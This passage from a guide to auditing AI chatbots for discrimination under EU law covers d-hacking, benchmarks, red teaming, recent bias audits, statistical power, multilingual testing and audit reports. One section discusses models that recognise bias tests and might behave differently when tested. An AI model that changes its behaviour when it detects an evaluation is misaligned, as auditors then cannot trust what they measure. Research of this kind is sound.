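To address necessity, the auditor runs other versions of the system on the same messages and scores the answers by the same rules, as the careers service did with its five versions. If the messages differed, a version might look fairer only because it received easier questions. The auditor must also measure whether the advice is still sound, because a chatbot could eliminate the gap between groups by giving everyone the same useless answer.

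Choosing the best of many versions tends to overstate the improvement. Suppose the service tries ten instructions that have no effect on the 12-point gap, each on a fresh sample of 250 men and 250 women. Through luck alone, the best of the ten will on average appear to have a gap of only five or six points. The service should test that instruction again on new messages.

A company might also look for a test that its system passes, a practice that legal and technical researchers call d-hacking. The four case studies in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* are partly a warning against it. The best protection is a record of every version and every test, including those that went badly.

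### Stereotype benchmarks and red teaming

A stereotype benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as pairs of sentences, that testers use to find out whether a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version. It measures associations the model has learned, whereas the question under equality law is whether an organisation's practice puts people at a disadvantage. A model can associate nurses with women without giving women worse career advice.

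A good benchmark score isn't conclusive either. In the *BiasLab* study, all ten models preferred female to male managers when they had to agree or disagree with statements about the two. That doesn't show whether any of them would recommend a management post to Anna as often as to Thomas. The earlier research on African American English found that models described the group favourably when it was named but still penalised its dialect. Benchmarks can help a company choose which models to test further, but they don't replace a test of the task itself.

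Red teaming means trying to provoke a system into its worst behaviour. Hartmann and colleagues explain that it shows a failure is possible but does not estimate how common it is, as an audit does. A single insult that a red team provokes may help to show that a company should have added a filter. But to find out how often staff who use a tool all day will read such insults, the auditor has to count them in ordinary conversations.

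Red-team results also depend on the attacker. In the last of the four case studies, seven language models each wrote 1,000 provocative question templates, and the researchers used these templates to rank four chatbots by how often they produced toxic text about women. Meta's Llama3-8B ranked worst across all seven attackers but best on the questions written by Mistral-7B.

### What recent audits found

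Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether a model's apparent bias depends on the form of the question. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They combined 12 invented applications in each field with 40 full names that suggested a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 40,726 prompts. The models rated applications from one to five, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four applications at a time.

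The reversal did not appear. The researchers had planned 36 comparisons, one for each combination of three fields, four groups and three forms of answer, and none remained significant after correction. In hiring, the models rated applications with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with White names, but shortlisted them 0.2 percentage points less often, from a base of 56 per cent. An application's position in the list had a larger effect than any name. The first of four gained 0.11 places, although this difference could have been due to chance.

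They also tested whether their method could detect bias by adding artificial penalties to the triage rankings. It estimated an artificial gap of 0.5 places as 0.48. It estimated smaller gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 places as 0.03 and 0.08, but could not distinguish either from zero. After collecting more hiring rankings, they could exclude a penalty for Black applicants of more than about 0.05 places. They could not exclude penalties of the size that the charity study had reported in lending or triage.

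In one side experiment, rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points. But the schedule had mistakenly paired Black names with weaker applications, and comparing like with like reduced the effect to 0.01. An auditor should always check that each group received the same mix of cases.

The pain study had a similar result on a different task. Young and Matthews varied each patient's race and sex, by stating them or through names, and collected 58,080 answers. They paired every answer with one about a White man with the same symptoms and, where the software allowed, the same random seed (a number that fixes the random choices in sampling). Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 had a p-value below 5 per cent, and none remained significant after correction across the whole study. Six remained significant after correction within a single model, and all six favoured Black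 patients, who received slightly higher pain ratings or more offers of opioids.

These audits make a large, general penalty on minority names seem unlikely in tasks of this kind. Roy and colleagues likewise found little or no name bias in résumé screening, including with Indian surnames that indicate caste. But the models in the two large audits returned numbers or fixed choices, and although Young and Matthews also asked for a sentence of reasons, they did not analyse it. The results are therefore weak evidence about summaries or advice, where a model can leave out a night shift without changing any score.

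In 2026, Kitahara and Yamaguchi found disparities in the six small models they asked to recommend jobs. When an advertisement used competitive instead of cooperative wording, the average score for female candidates fell from 7.53 to 6.72 out of ten. The average for men fell from 7.11 to 6.85, which was not a significant change. The job titles had also differed, but women's scores still fell by 0.69 points without them.

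A court would compare women with men who faced the same advertisement. Under the competitive wording, women scored 6.72 and men 6.85, a gap of 0.13 points. The gap between ethnic groups was also small when advertisements asked for cultural fit. That wording lowered everyone's scores, Black candidates' most of all, but Black candidates still scored slightly higher than White candidates, at 6.25 against 6.16. The clearest gap appeared under advertisements that welcomed under-represented groups, where White candidates scored 7.16 and otherwise identical Black candidates 8.45. The Race Equality Directive also protects White applicants, so an employer who used such scores could face a claim from them.

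The different results are compatible because Kitahara and Yamaguchi used small models and stated each candidate's sex or race, while Vohra and Ravikiran used much larger models and gave only the candidates' names.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when the prompt looks like a test. To find out whether their five models could recognise one, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. When the request contained four applications that were identical except for the names, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list every time. Without a list, they described 89 per cent of these requests that way. They also ranked the four applications equal in every case, so the comparison provided no evidence of their preferences.

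But the models ranked the applications equal just as consistently when the only difference was a hobby, and identified those requests as bias tests just as often. The study therefore cannot show whether the models were hiding a preference or just treating otherwise identical applications alike.

Giving the models a list of options also influenced their answers. With a list, they identified 74 per cent of requests as fairness tests even when the names signalled no difference between groups and the applications varied in quality. Without a list, they identified 5 per cent. When the applications varied in quality and the names signalled different groups, the rate without a list was 2 per cent, and for single applications it was zero. An auditor should therefore send one realistic message at a time, in the format that the organisation uses, and then ask an open question to check whether the model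 recognised the message as a test.

### Why a null result does not prove compliance

"No significant difference" can mean that the groups are treated alike or that the audit was too small. Young and Matthews report the smallest difference that each comparison could probably have detected:

smallest detectable difference = 2.80 × s / √n

Here n is the number of pairs, s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, and 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. For the careers chatbot, s is about 0.67. The smallest gap the audit could detect is 12 points with 250 pairs and 19 points with 100 pairs.

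To show equal treatment, a company can choose a margin in advance, such as three percentage points, and show that any gap is smaller. Failing to find a gap is not enough. If the true rates were both 36 per cent, this would take about 4,400 independent answers per group. The margin is open to dispute, because EU law sets no threshold for a particular disadvantage. In the pain study, every difference in pain ratings was smaller than one point out of ten. But on the 50 clinician-written cases, the researchers could rule out a gap of five percentage points in offers of opioids for only 170 of 238 comparisons, and a gap of that size would matter to a patient refused a painkiller.

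Even a precise null result covers only what the auditor tested. A gap could still appear with another signal, in longer conversations or after the next update. An overall result does not settle an individual case either, since a recruiter may still have rejected Emre because of a sentence about his origin.

A careful null result helps a respondent. If the careers service tested the current version of the text generator with real messages and several signals, and ruled out gaps above three points, a claimant relying on twenty screenshots would struggle to maintain a presumption of discrimination.

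### Results in English and other languages

Most of the audits above used English prompts and American groups. A European court may need to know how a system treats people of Turkish, Roma or Moroccan origin, and names that signal these groups may have different associations in a model's training data.

Languages also differ in how they reveal a writer's sex. An English speaker can write "I have just graduated" without revealing it, but a Polish speaker writing in the past tense usually cannot, because the verb ending differs for men and women. Removing names may therefore hide the writer's sex in an English message but not in a Polish one. An auditor who replaces the writer's name in a Polish message with one of the other sex must also change the verb endings, or they will not match the name.

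Scoring can work in one language and fail in another. Guey and colleagues tested models in 12 languages and found that their software had recorded some disagreements in Russian, Arabic, Bengali and French as neutral answers. The error affected 4.9 per cent of all responses, and correcting it did not change the direction of their findings. An auditor who checked only the English answers would have missed it.

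The Austrian employment service advertises its careers chatbot in more than 100 languages. Testing all of them, with 1,830 answers in each, would take more than 183,000 answers for a single comparison between men and women. An auditor could instead start with the languages that most users write in and those that minority groups use. Sending the same question in German and Turkish would also be useful, since less detailed answers in Turkish could support an indirect discrimination claim like the Yoruba speaker's.

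### What an audit report should contain

- the model version, system prompt, settings and dates, and how these differ from what users get
- the source of the messages, and any that the auditor left out
- the signals for each group, with separate results for each
- the outcome, its connection to a loss, and the scoring rules with the rate of agreement between raters
- the number of different messages and of answers, the rates for each group, and the confidence interval for the gap
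- the noise floor and the smallest gap that the audit could detect
- the main comparison chosen in advance, the number of others, and the method of correction
- the alternatives tested on the same messages, including those that failed
- the languages, groups and uses that the audit did not cover
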